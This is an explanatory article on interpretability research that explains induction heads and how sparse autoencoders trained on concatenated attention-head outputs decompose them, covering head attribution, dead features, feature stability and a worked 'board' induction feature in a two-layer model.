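# Decomposing Induction Head Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Attention Layers

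## Induction heads, their apparent redundancy, and sparse autoencoders

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated text. When a word appears again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads in very small models, named them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and noted that large models form many of them. It was unclear why a model would need many, since they all seemed to do the same thing.

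In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to study that question. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks another model's internal vectors into parts that a person can often interpret. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes.

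### Inside an attention layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. After each token, it gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit gives that entry a higher probability of coming next.

A transformer holds one vector per token position, and each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI transformer used in much of this research, each vector has 768 numbers. MLP layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Without attention layers, the model could predict a token only from the one just before it.

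An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 Small, 144 in all). For the token at position $i$, one head does the following:

1. It computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream at $i$, and a key vector $k_j$ from the residual stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The weight $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$.
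3. It computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position and adds the values up in proportion to the weights: $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. This sum is the head output, $z$.
4. It multiplies $z_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at $i$.

The first two steps determine where the head attends, and the other two determine what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues named the two halves the QK circuit (query and key) and the OV circuit (output and value). The circuits use separate weights, so one can hold the attention pattern fixed and study the OV circuit alone. With the pattern fixed, what the head writes is a linear function of what it reads. The heads in a layer do not interact, and the layer's output is the sum of what each head writes.

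### How induction works

If each name is a single token, a model with induction heads will favour "Potter" as the next token after "Harry Potter put down the letter. Then Harry". This prediction requires two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head in an early layer. It attends from "Potter" to the token before it, "Harry", and copies that token's identity into the residual stream at "Potter". It writes the copy into different directions from those that encode "Potter" itself, so the vector there now encodes both the current token and the previous one.

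The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At the second "Harry", its query encodes the current token. Its keys come from the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "Potter" also encodes "Harry". Because the query matches this key, most of the attention goes to "Potter". The OV circuit then copies the identity of the attended token into the residual stream, which raises the logit of "Potter".

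A single attention layer cannot do this. A head computes its attention score from the two positions it compares, and the position of "Potter" holds no information about the preceding token unless an earlier layer has copied it there. GPT-2 also seems to have a second mechanism for doing this, in which an earlier head at the second "Harry" attends to the first "Harry" and copies its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

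The rule does not depend on the particular tokens. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The heads also follow the rule when it gives the wrong prediction. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the short period of training when induction heads form. The model became much better at predicting repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

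Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well the textbook account describes real heads in two-layer models, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this prevented. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches (and to the first token of the text otherwise) recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from attention that neither rule describes, even though two-layer models are about the simplest that can have an induction head.

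### The induction score and the redundancy puzzle

Identifying the mechanism from the weights is much harder in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token or tokens (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They used random tokens to exclude simpler heads that attend to any earlier token that would plausibly come next, whether or not the pattern has occurred before.

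The induction score measures the first property. If the token at position $t$ occurred earlier, at position $s$, then induction predicts the token at $s+1$, and the score is the average of $A_{t,s+1}$ over all such cases. When a block of 25 random tokens repeats once, each repeated token's earlier copy is 25 positions back, so the head should attend 24 positions back. A head that always did so would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly over 50 tokens would score 0.02. Olsson and colleagues call their version a prefix-matching score. They repeated blocks of this length four times and averaged over ten examples.

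By this kind of test, models have many induction heads. Kissane and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with first observing that language models contain many "seemingly redundant" ones, and call the reason for them a long-standing open question. The heads may really be copies, since several heads can push a logit further than one, and a model with spares can lose a head with little effect on its performance. Or they may do different jobs that the test is too coarse to distinguish.

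There was already some reason to suspect the test. Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters, all of which count as induction heads by the definition above, and looked at what they did on more meaningful text:

| What the head does | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies repeated text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
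| Matches lines that follow the same abstract template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The copying score runs from −1 to 1. The translation head attends to the word in another language that means what comes next. Random tokens have nothing to translate, so the head falls back on exact matches and looks like an ordinary induction head. These three hand-picked examples show that heads with high induction scores can do quite different things, but not how common such differences are.

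Tests on repeated random text also fail to distinguish heads that need only one matching token from heads that need two or more. A few tokens into the second copy of a block, every token follows a run of matching tokens, so both kinds of head pass. Olsson and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had seen both kinds.

### Features in superposition

It is hard to settle the matter by examining each head and writing down its job, because the parts of a neural network often have several jobs. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to, or does, two or more unrelated things. They first found this in single neurons, and it also occurs in attention heads.

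The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is a direction in the vector space that represents something, such as "the next token is 'Potter'". A 768-dimensional space can fit only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Put three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

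- "Potter" comes next: $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$
- the sentence is a question: $d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- the text is about pets: $d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the vector is $(2, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and setting negative values to zero removes them. If the first two features are both present with strength 2, the vector is $(1,\ 1.73)$ and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so both features appear at half their true strength. Packing extra features into a space therefore causes little interference only when few of them are active at the same time. Each axis of the plane responds to at least two of the three features, as a polysemantic neuron does.

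Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions from the vectors alone, without any labels. It has two parts. The encoder takes a vector $h$ from the model and computes an activation for each feature, with a threshold that sets most of them to zero:

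$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant:

$$\hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

The set of directions $d_i$ is the dictionary, and it normally has several times as many entries as $h$ has dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, over a large number of vectors, to make this loss small:

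$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the activations and is weighted by $\lambda$. Each $d_i$ normally has length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making all the activations tiny and the directions long.

Suppose that training has found the three directions from the plane above, that the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and that both constants are zero. The model produces $h = (2,\ 0.3)$. The encoder computes 2, −0.74 and −1.26, and the threshold leaves activations of 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is $2 \times d_1 = (2, 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0,\ 0.3)$. The only active feature is "Potter comes next". With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29$.

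The example also shows a flaw in the penalty, which pulls activations below their true values. An activation of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss than 2, at 0.2875, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises. Some later designs change the threshold to avoid this. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate cut-off for each feature, and Top-k autoencoders keep the $k$ largest activations and drop the rest. The usual measure of sparsity for all these designs is L0, the average number of features active on a token.

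To interpret a feature, researchers look at the passages of text that activate it most strongly. Many features have a clear meaning, but a dictionary is not a list of the model's true parts. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, though the common and clear ones tend to recur. A general feature may also fail to activate where it should because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction. It is safest to treat a feature as a hypothesis and test it with experiments on the model itself.

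### Why look at what a head writes

Most early evidence on induction heads concerned where they attend, and the induction score measures only that. Attention weights alone can mislead. Because they must sum to one, a head with nothing to match still has to attend somewhere, and induction heads then attend to the first token of the text. The value vectors at such tokens are small, so even a large weight there adds little to the head's output. Strong prefix matching also doesn't guarantee copying, since the translation head had a higher prefix-matching score than the literal copier but a far lower copying score.

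In the "Harry Potter" example, the identity of "Potter" has almost no influence on whether the induction head attends to it, because the match depends entirely on the information that "Harry" came before. But the head then writes "Potter". Two heads can attend to the same position and write different information about it, and one head can write different information on different occasions. Decomposing the outputs into features is one way to distinguish these cases. According to Barez and colleagues, though, attention outputs remain less studied with sparse autoencoders than either the residual stream or the MLP layers.

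A feature for "'Potter' comes next" identifies what information the head moved to the second "Harry" but not why the head attended to "Potter". The QK circuits determine where a head attends, and Kissane and colleagues list them among the things their method leaves unexplained.

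## Training a dictionary on attention outputs and crediting its features to heads

Kissane and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each attention layer they studied. Its input is the outputs of all the heads in the layer, joined end to end:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = [\,z_1,\ z_2,\ \dots,\ z_n\,]$$

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 Small layer outputs 64 numbers, so the joined vector has 768. The first 64 always come from one head, the next 64 from another, and so on. The autoencoder learns to write this vector as a sum of a few features:

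$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

As before, $f_i$ is a feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction (with length one) and $b$ is a constant. The new term $\varepsilon$ is the error, or whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Including the error makes the equation exact, so a researcher can put the right-hand side back into the model without changing the model's behaviour. Deleting one feature then removes only $f_i d_i$. Without the error term, the result would mix the effect of deleting the feature with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

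### Why train on joined head outputs

One alternative is to train on the layer's output, after the output matrix $W_O$ has been applied. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features there, because the output is a linear function of $z_{\text{cat}}$. But each coordinate of $z_{\text{cat}}$ belongs to a particular head, and $W_O$ removes that separation by adding the contributions of all the heads into the same 768 dimensions.

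The two choices may not be quite equivalent. Training minimises squared error, and $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the same reconstruction error can be large in one space and small in the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that $W_O$ compresses the head outputs into a smaller part of the space. A dictionary trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$ may therefore use some of its features to represent differences that hardly reach the residual stream.

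Another option is to train one autoencoder per head, so that every feature belongs to a single head. But if the model represents something as a combination of several heads' outputs, separate autoencoders would split it up. An autoencoder trained on the joined vector can learn features that draw on one head or many.

The sparsity penalty favours joint features. Suppose two heads always write together, each with strength 1. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2. A single feature spanning both heads, with a direction of length one, would reconstruct the vector equally well with an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A feature that spans two heads is therefore good evidence that their outputs occur together, but weaker evidence that the rest of the model uses them as a unit.

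### Two ways to credit a feature to heads

Since the input consists of one slice per head, so does each feature direction: $d_i = [d_{i,1}, \dots, d_{i,n}]$. Weight-based head attribution compares the lengths of these slices. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Computing a head's share of a feature requires only the trained decoder and no text. Sorting the dictionary by this share shows which features belong most to a given head. Kissane and colleagues describe the length of a head's decoder slice as a proxy for how strongly the head writes the feature.

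Direct feature attribution instead explains a single activation on a single token. Before the threshold, a feature's activation is the dot product of the input with the feature's encoder weights $w_i$, plus a constant that the formula leaves out. A dot product over the whole vector is the sum of the dot products over its slices:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = w_i \cdot z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k$$

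Each term is one head's contribution, and the split is exact. It can go one step further, because each head output is itself a weighted sum of value vectors. If $A^{k}_{t,s}$ is the attention that head $k$ pays from the current position $t$ to an earlier position $s$, then

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k \sum_s A^{k}_{t,s}\,\bigl(w_{i,k} \cdot v^{k}_s\bigr)$$

This split gives the contribution of each source token through each head. It keeps the attention patterns frozen, treating every $A^{k}_{t,s}$ as a fixed number. In the real model, a different token at position $s$ would change both the value vector and the attention. The split therefore shows which tokens supplied the information, given where the heads attended.

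Kissane and colleagues also apply the split recursively. If they freeze the model's normalisation steps as well, each value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its position, which is a sum of earlier layers' outputs. They can then trace a feature back to features in earlier attention layers. Their tool stops at MLP layers because these are not linear.

### An example with three heads

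Take a layer with three heads whose outputs have two numbers each. One feature has these decoder and encoder weights, and the heads produce these outputs on one token:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder slice | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) |
| Length of the slice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Weight-based share** | **57%** | **43%** | **0%** |
| Encoder slice | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0) |
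| Head output on this token | (0.6, 0.2) | (−0.4, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Contribution on this token | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| **Share of the activation** | **10%** | **90%** | **0%** |

The slice lengths add up to 1.4, so head 1's share is 0.8/1.4, or 57%. Head 2 supplies 2.7 of the total contribution of 3, or 90%. The feature belongs slightly more to head 1 by its weights, but head 2 is mostly responsible for activating it here.

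Head 2's contribution can be split by source token. Suppose the head places 0.9 of its attention on "Potter" and 0.1 on the first token of the text. If the encoder slice has a dot product of 2.9 with the value vector at "Potter" and 0.9 with the value vector at the first token, the contributions are 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which add up to 2.7.

The two measures can disagree simply because the contributions are measured on a single token, while the weight-based shares are the same for every token. On another token, head 1 might write strongly and head 2 hardly at all. Averaging the contributions over many tokens removes this source of disagreement.

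The encoder and decoder still have different roles in a dictionary trained on attention outputs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of encoder weights, which determine when it activates, and decoder weights, which determine what it writes. The paper studies other kinds of dictionary, but the distinction applies here too. If heads 1 and 2 always write together, the encoder can detect the feature from head 2 alone, while the decoder still has to reconstruct the outputs of both.

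Contributions can also be negative, when a head reduces the activation of a feature that the other heads activate. With contributions of 4, −1 and 0, the shares would be 133%, −33% and 0%. Slice lengths are never negative, so weight-based shares cannot show negative contributions. Neither measure accounts for $W_O$, so a head with half of a feature's weight need not have half of its effect on the model's predictions. Measuring that effect requires an experiment on the model.

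What a head's share means also depends on the number of heads in the layer. If a feature is spread evenly, each head's share is 12.5% with 8 heads and 8.3% with 12, so a share of 50% is four times the even share in the first case and six times in the second.

### The dictionaries and how they were tested

Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries for the second layer of GELU-2L, all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. GELU-2L is a two-layer model with 8 heads per layer that co-author Neel Nanda had built for interpretability research.

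The GELU-2L and Gemma-2B dictionaries have 16,384 features. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576, except in layers 5 and 7, where they have 49,152. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so even the larger dictionaries have too few features for every token to have its own induction feature.

The training text was web pages for all three models, except that 20% of the text for GELU-2L was code. The researchers collected hundreds of millions to billions of activation vectors and shuffled them, since neighbouring tokens give similar vectors. They cut the text into passages of 128 tokens, so the training data contained no induction over longer distances. For GELU-2L and GPT-2 Small, they periodically reset features that almost never activated. Training each dictionary took one night on a single graphics processor.

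They measured fidelity by putting the reconstruction into the model in place of the real head outputs, without the error term. If $L$ is the intact model's average prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the layer's output, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than deleting the layer scores 0%.

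To measure interpretability, two of the authors inspected 30 random features from each dictionary. They left out features that had not activated once in 100,000 inputs. For each of the others they looked at the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, some weaker examples, the tokens it favoured, and its attributions to heads and source tokens. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern throughout. Selected results are below, with layers numbered from zero:

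| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
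| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

The raters could interpret most features in most layers, with an average of 80% across the layers of GPT-2 Small. But 30 features are too few to rank most layers. Layers 4 and 8 clearly differ, while the intervals for layers 5 and 11 overlap widely. The intervals cover only sampling error, not mistakes of judgement by the raters, who had built the dictionaries themselves. Kissane and colleagues expected some mistakes in both directions.

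The Gemma-2B dictionary used several times as many features per token as the others and still recovered less of the loss. The method can therefore be applied to a larger model, but weaker scores on a single layer are little evidence that it works as well there.

### Why the fidelity scores are hard to interpret

Loss recovered depends heavily on how much the loss rises when the activations are replaced with zeros. Suppose the intact loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.1. If zeroing the layer's output raises the loss to 3.5, the score is 80%. If zeroing raises it to 10, the same reconstruction loss of 3.1 scores 98.6%. Zeroing the residual stream is far more harmful than zeroing one attention layer's output, so residual-stream dictionaries tend to get higher scores even when their reconstructions raise the loss more.

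Zeros are also a harsh baseline, since a model does not normally receive them from an attention layer. Replacing the output with its average, or with the output from another text, would increase the loss less and so give a lower score for the same reconstruction. Kissane and colleagues used zeros to match earlier work and recommend reporting the raw losses too.

A small increase in the model's loss is weak evidence that an attention dictionary has captured most of what the heads write. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries for attention layers, MLP layers and the residual stream. All three left a roughly similar share of variance unexplained, but the residual-stream dictionaries raised the loss more. They conjecture that any one layer supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so even a poor reconstruction of that layer does little harm.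 The increase in loss is also an average over all text, so it could hide a poor reconstruction on the tokens where induction occurs.

### Later dictionaries

Few researchers now need to train an attention dictionary from scratch. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, provides dictionaries for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For its attention dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues followed Kissane and colleagues in training on the joined head outputs before $W_O$, so weight-based head attribution still works. These dictionaries are JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 to 131,000 features, trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens. Training penalised the number of active features directly, which avoids pushing activations to be smaller.

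He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*. They used a Top-k design with either 32,000 or 128,000 features. In their tests on the residual stream, this design reduced L0 to about 50, from about 150 with the older design, and reconstruction was equal or better. They trained the attention dictionaries after $W_O$, where the decoder directions have no head slices, so weight-based shares can't be computed. One can still compute each head's contribution to an activation, because the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

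### Features that never activate

A feature is dead if it never activates on a large sample of text. Dead features waste space, and attention dictionaries have a lot of them. About 24% of the features in the GELU-2L dictionary were dead, despite the resets during training.

He and colleagues wrote that dead features were rarely an issue in Llama Scope, though the activation frequencies they plotted came from residual-stream dictionaries. Wang and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, later examined the whole collection and found many more dead features in the attention dictionaries. They then trained new dictionaries on the same model under matched settings. With 32,768 features and an L0 of 64, these shares of the features never activated in 10 million tokens:

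| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 76% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 55% | 8% |
| 23 | 57% | 0.09% |

The gap persisted across different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. In the worst case, 94% of the features in an attention dictionary were dead.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the data. They measured how many dimensions the activations really use, with a quantity called effective rank. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how widely the data spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_k$ as each value's share of their total, the effective rank is

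$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr)$$

Data that spread equally along two directions of a four-dimensional space, and not at all along the others, have an effective rank of 2. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, the attention output had an effective rank of 515 out of 768.

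An autoencoder's features normally start in random directions, many of which point mostly into the part of the space that attention outputs hardly use. Wang and colleagues instead started all the features inside the subspace where the data vary most. In dictionaries of 32,768 features with an L0 of 50, this cut the average number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. For a dictionary of a million features, they also had to change the optimiser, and the share of dead features then fell from 87% to below 1%. Starting the features in a random subspace of the same size made the problem worse, so the improvement came from the choice of subspace.

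The remedy supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, but they say the causal mechanism is still unresolved. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) offer one possible mechanism in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. In some layers of protein and genomic models, the data varied along so few directions that most features could never rank among the $k$ most active, and so died. Rescaling the data to vary equally in every direction eliminated these deaths.

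Their main finding is a different cause of dead features, a large constant offset in the activations that keeps some features permanently below the threshold. Subtracting the average activation removes this offset. The offset matters little for the language models they tested, since dictionaries with no dead features were possible for all of them.

Reviving dead features improved reconstruction only modestly. In the dictionaries with an L0 of 50, the error fell by about 5%, and the features remained about as interpretable as before. The main problem with dead features is that they make a dictionary smaller than its nominal size, so it may lack features for rarer patterns. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionaries after $W_O$, which reduces the effective rank, so the rates of dead features they report probably overstate the problem for dictionaries trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$.

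### How far to trust the features that do activate

Even a dictionary without dead features can divide concepts differently from the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary may then have no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model uses one.

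The sparsity penalty also encourages absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that begin with S. If a feature for one such word can represent both the word and its first letter, activating the general feature too only increases the penalty.

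Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when a general feature is cheaper than several specific ones. They use "absorption" for the reverse case, in which specific concepts collapse into a shared direction. Suppose $k$ related concepts are active at once, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, $k$ specific features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. One general feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general feature is cheaper when

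$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

On artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of this value in all 30 settings they tested.

The same comparison suggests that the training objective favours token-specific features for induction. Usually only one token is next by induction, so $k = 1$. A specific feature such as "'Potter' is next by induction" then gives a loss of $\lambda$, while a general feature for "some token is next by induction" gives $\lambda + \alpha^2$. The specific feature always has the lower loss, if the dictionary has room for it. A dictionary full of token-specific induction features therefore does not show that the model lacks a more general representation.

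Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much features depend on the random seed by training pairs of dictionaries that differed only in seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of a single feature in the other dictionary. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, 42% of features were shared, compared with only 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so an interpretable feature may not appear again with a different seed.

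Most of those dictionaries used the Top-k design. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, the older kind that Kissane and colleagues used, were more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that such dictionaries shared over 90% of their features, but those dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. They trained 96 Top-k dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features activated less often and were more likely to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Even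 deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

The unstable features were more than noise, because together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Each run divided that subspace differently. If this also happens in attention dictionaries, the credit each head receives could depend on the run. For example, one run might find one feature in head 1 and another in head 2, while a second run on the same model finds two mixtures of them, each with about half its weight in each head. Both seed studies worked mainly with MLP outputs and the residual stream, so it is unclear how much head shares vary in practice. A feature that seems to belong to several heads therefore needs a test on the heads themselves.

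## A feature for "board is next" in a two-layer model

The first induction feature that Kissane and colleagues studied in depth comes from layer 1 of GELU-2L, the model's second and last layer. They noticed it while looking through the first 50 features of the dictionary. It activated on repeated tokens and raised the logit of "board" the most. A large part of its direction lay in the slice for head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero), an induction head.

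They guessed that the feature means "'board' is next by induction". If a text contains "blackboard", split into the tokens "black" and "board", the feature should activate the next time "black" appears. The guess could be wrong if the feature also activates in other places, affects the predictions differently, or depends on other information.

### When it fires

To check the guess on ordinary text, the researchers wrote a simple rule that marks a position if the token there came directly before "board" earlier in the text. The rule also covers some inexact repetitions. The researchers then compared the marked positions with the feature's activations.

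Strong activations fell almost entirely on marked positions, but many weak ones fell elsewhere. Some of these were inexact repetitions that the rule had missed. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that the dictionary is probably too small for all the model's features, so it may represent a missing one by weakly activating several others. They add that superposition would cause some interference. When they weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from "board" induction. Strong activations also matter more for interpretation because they change the model's predictions more.

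In a million tokens, 68 positions fitted the rule's pattern but did not activate the feature. The researchers read all 68 and judged that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token. In one passage of computer code, "on" comes before "Board" once, and then before "Challenge", "Offer" and other words, each of which appears twice on its line. The second "on" in a line therefore has a much better match in the "on" just before it. These misses are evidence against the rule more than against the feature, though the researchers already had a hypothesis in mind when they judged them.

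The correlation between the feature's activation and the rule was only 0.50. Part of the shortfall comes from comparing a varying number with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a feature activates on exactly the marked positions, and that these are rare. If its activations there have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the correlation is approximately

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2}}$$

This is 0.71 when $s$ equals $\mu$, so even a perfect detector can score well below 1. A perfect detector would score 0.50 only if the standard deviation were 1.7 times the mean. The weak activations on unmarked positions probably account for some of the gap.

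### Two broader readings

The feature might have a more general meaning. It could activate whenever any token is next by induction, or whenever the model expects "board" for any reason. Kissane and colleagues tested the first possibility on a repeated sequence of random tokens that included "board". For the second, they wrote sentences in which "board" is an obvious continuation without any repetition, such as one about a student whose fingernails scrape along "a chalk". The readings predict different results:

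| Reading | Repeated random tokens | Classroom sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any token is next by induction | Active throughout the second copy | Inactive |
| "Board" is likely for any reason | Active just before "board" | Active |
| "Board" is next by induction | Active just before "board" | Inactive |
| **Observed** | **Active just before "board"** | **Inactive** |

Rewriting the classroom sentence so that "chalkboard" also appeared earlier made the feature activate. The model predicted "board" in both versions, so the activation depends on the repetition. The evidence against the second reading comes from a few handwritten sentences, but they separate the prediction of "board" from an earlier occurrence of it, and the two usually occur together in natural text.

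### What it does to the prediction

A feature's direct effect on the logits can be computed from the weights. Multiplying the feature's direction $d_i$ by the output matrix $W_O$ gives the vector it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by $W_U$, which maps the residual stream to logits, gives the feature's effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. This feature raises the logit of "board" the most. The calculation is approximate because it ignores the MLP and normalisation that follow the attention layer.

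The researchers therefore also deleted the feature from the running model wherever it activated in 10 million tokens and measured the change in prediction loss. Positions where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase in loss.

That figure is good evidence that the feature mostly promotes "board", but weaker evidence that it does so at the right times. Suppose the model gives "board" a probability of 50%, and deleting the feature lowers its logit by 1. The probability falls to 27%. The loss rises by 0.62 if "board" is correct, and falls by 0.38 if another token is correct, because that token's probability goes up. So deleting a feature that only promotes "board" can increase the loss only where "board" is correct. Such a feature would score 100% however badly timed it was, so the remaining 18% must come from effects on other tokens.

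The feature can affect the logits directly or through the MLP in the same layer. The researchers deleted it from one route at a time and found that the direct route mattered more. Positions where "board" was correct accounted for 84% of the loss increase from deleting it on the direct route, but only 55% on the MLP route. The researchers did not investigate what the MLP does with the feature.

Barez and colleagues also recommend testing sufficiency, which means checking whether activating only the feature produces the expected behaviour. Here that would mean switching the feature on in a text with no earlier "board" and seeing whether the model predicts "board".

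### What computes it

Direct feature attribution, which splits an activation into exact contributions from each head, attributes this feature almost entirely to head 1.6. Across 10 million tokens, this head accounts for 94% of the variance. The researchers calculated this figure by squaring each head's contributions, summing the squares for each head, and dividing head 1.6's sum by the total for all heads. Squaring increases the largest contributor's share. If one head always contributes 4 and another always contributes 1, the first supplies 80% of the activation but 16/17, or 94%, of the squares. Head 1.6 clearly dominates, but the other heads may contribute more than 6% of the activation.

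The same method identifies which source tokens supplied the information. Earlier "board" tokens explain most of the variance, and more than 99.9% of it when the feature's activation is above 5. Head 1.6 also attends mostly to "board" tokens when the feature is active. Strong activations therefore come from copying "board", as the standard account of induction predicts.

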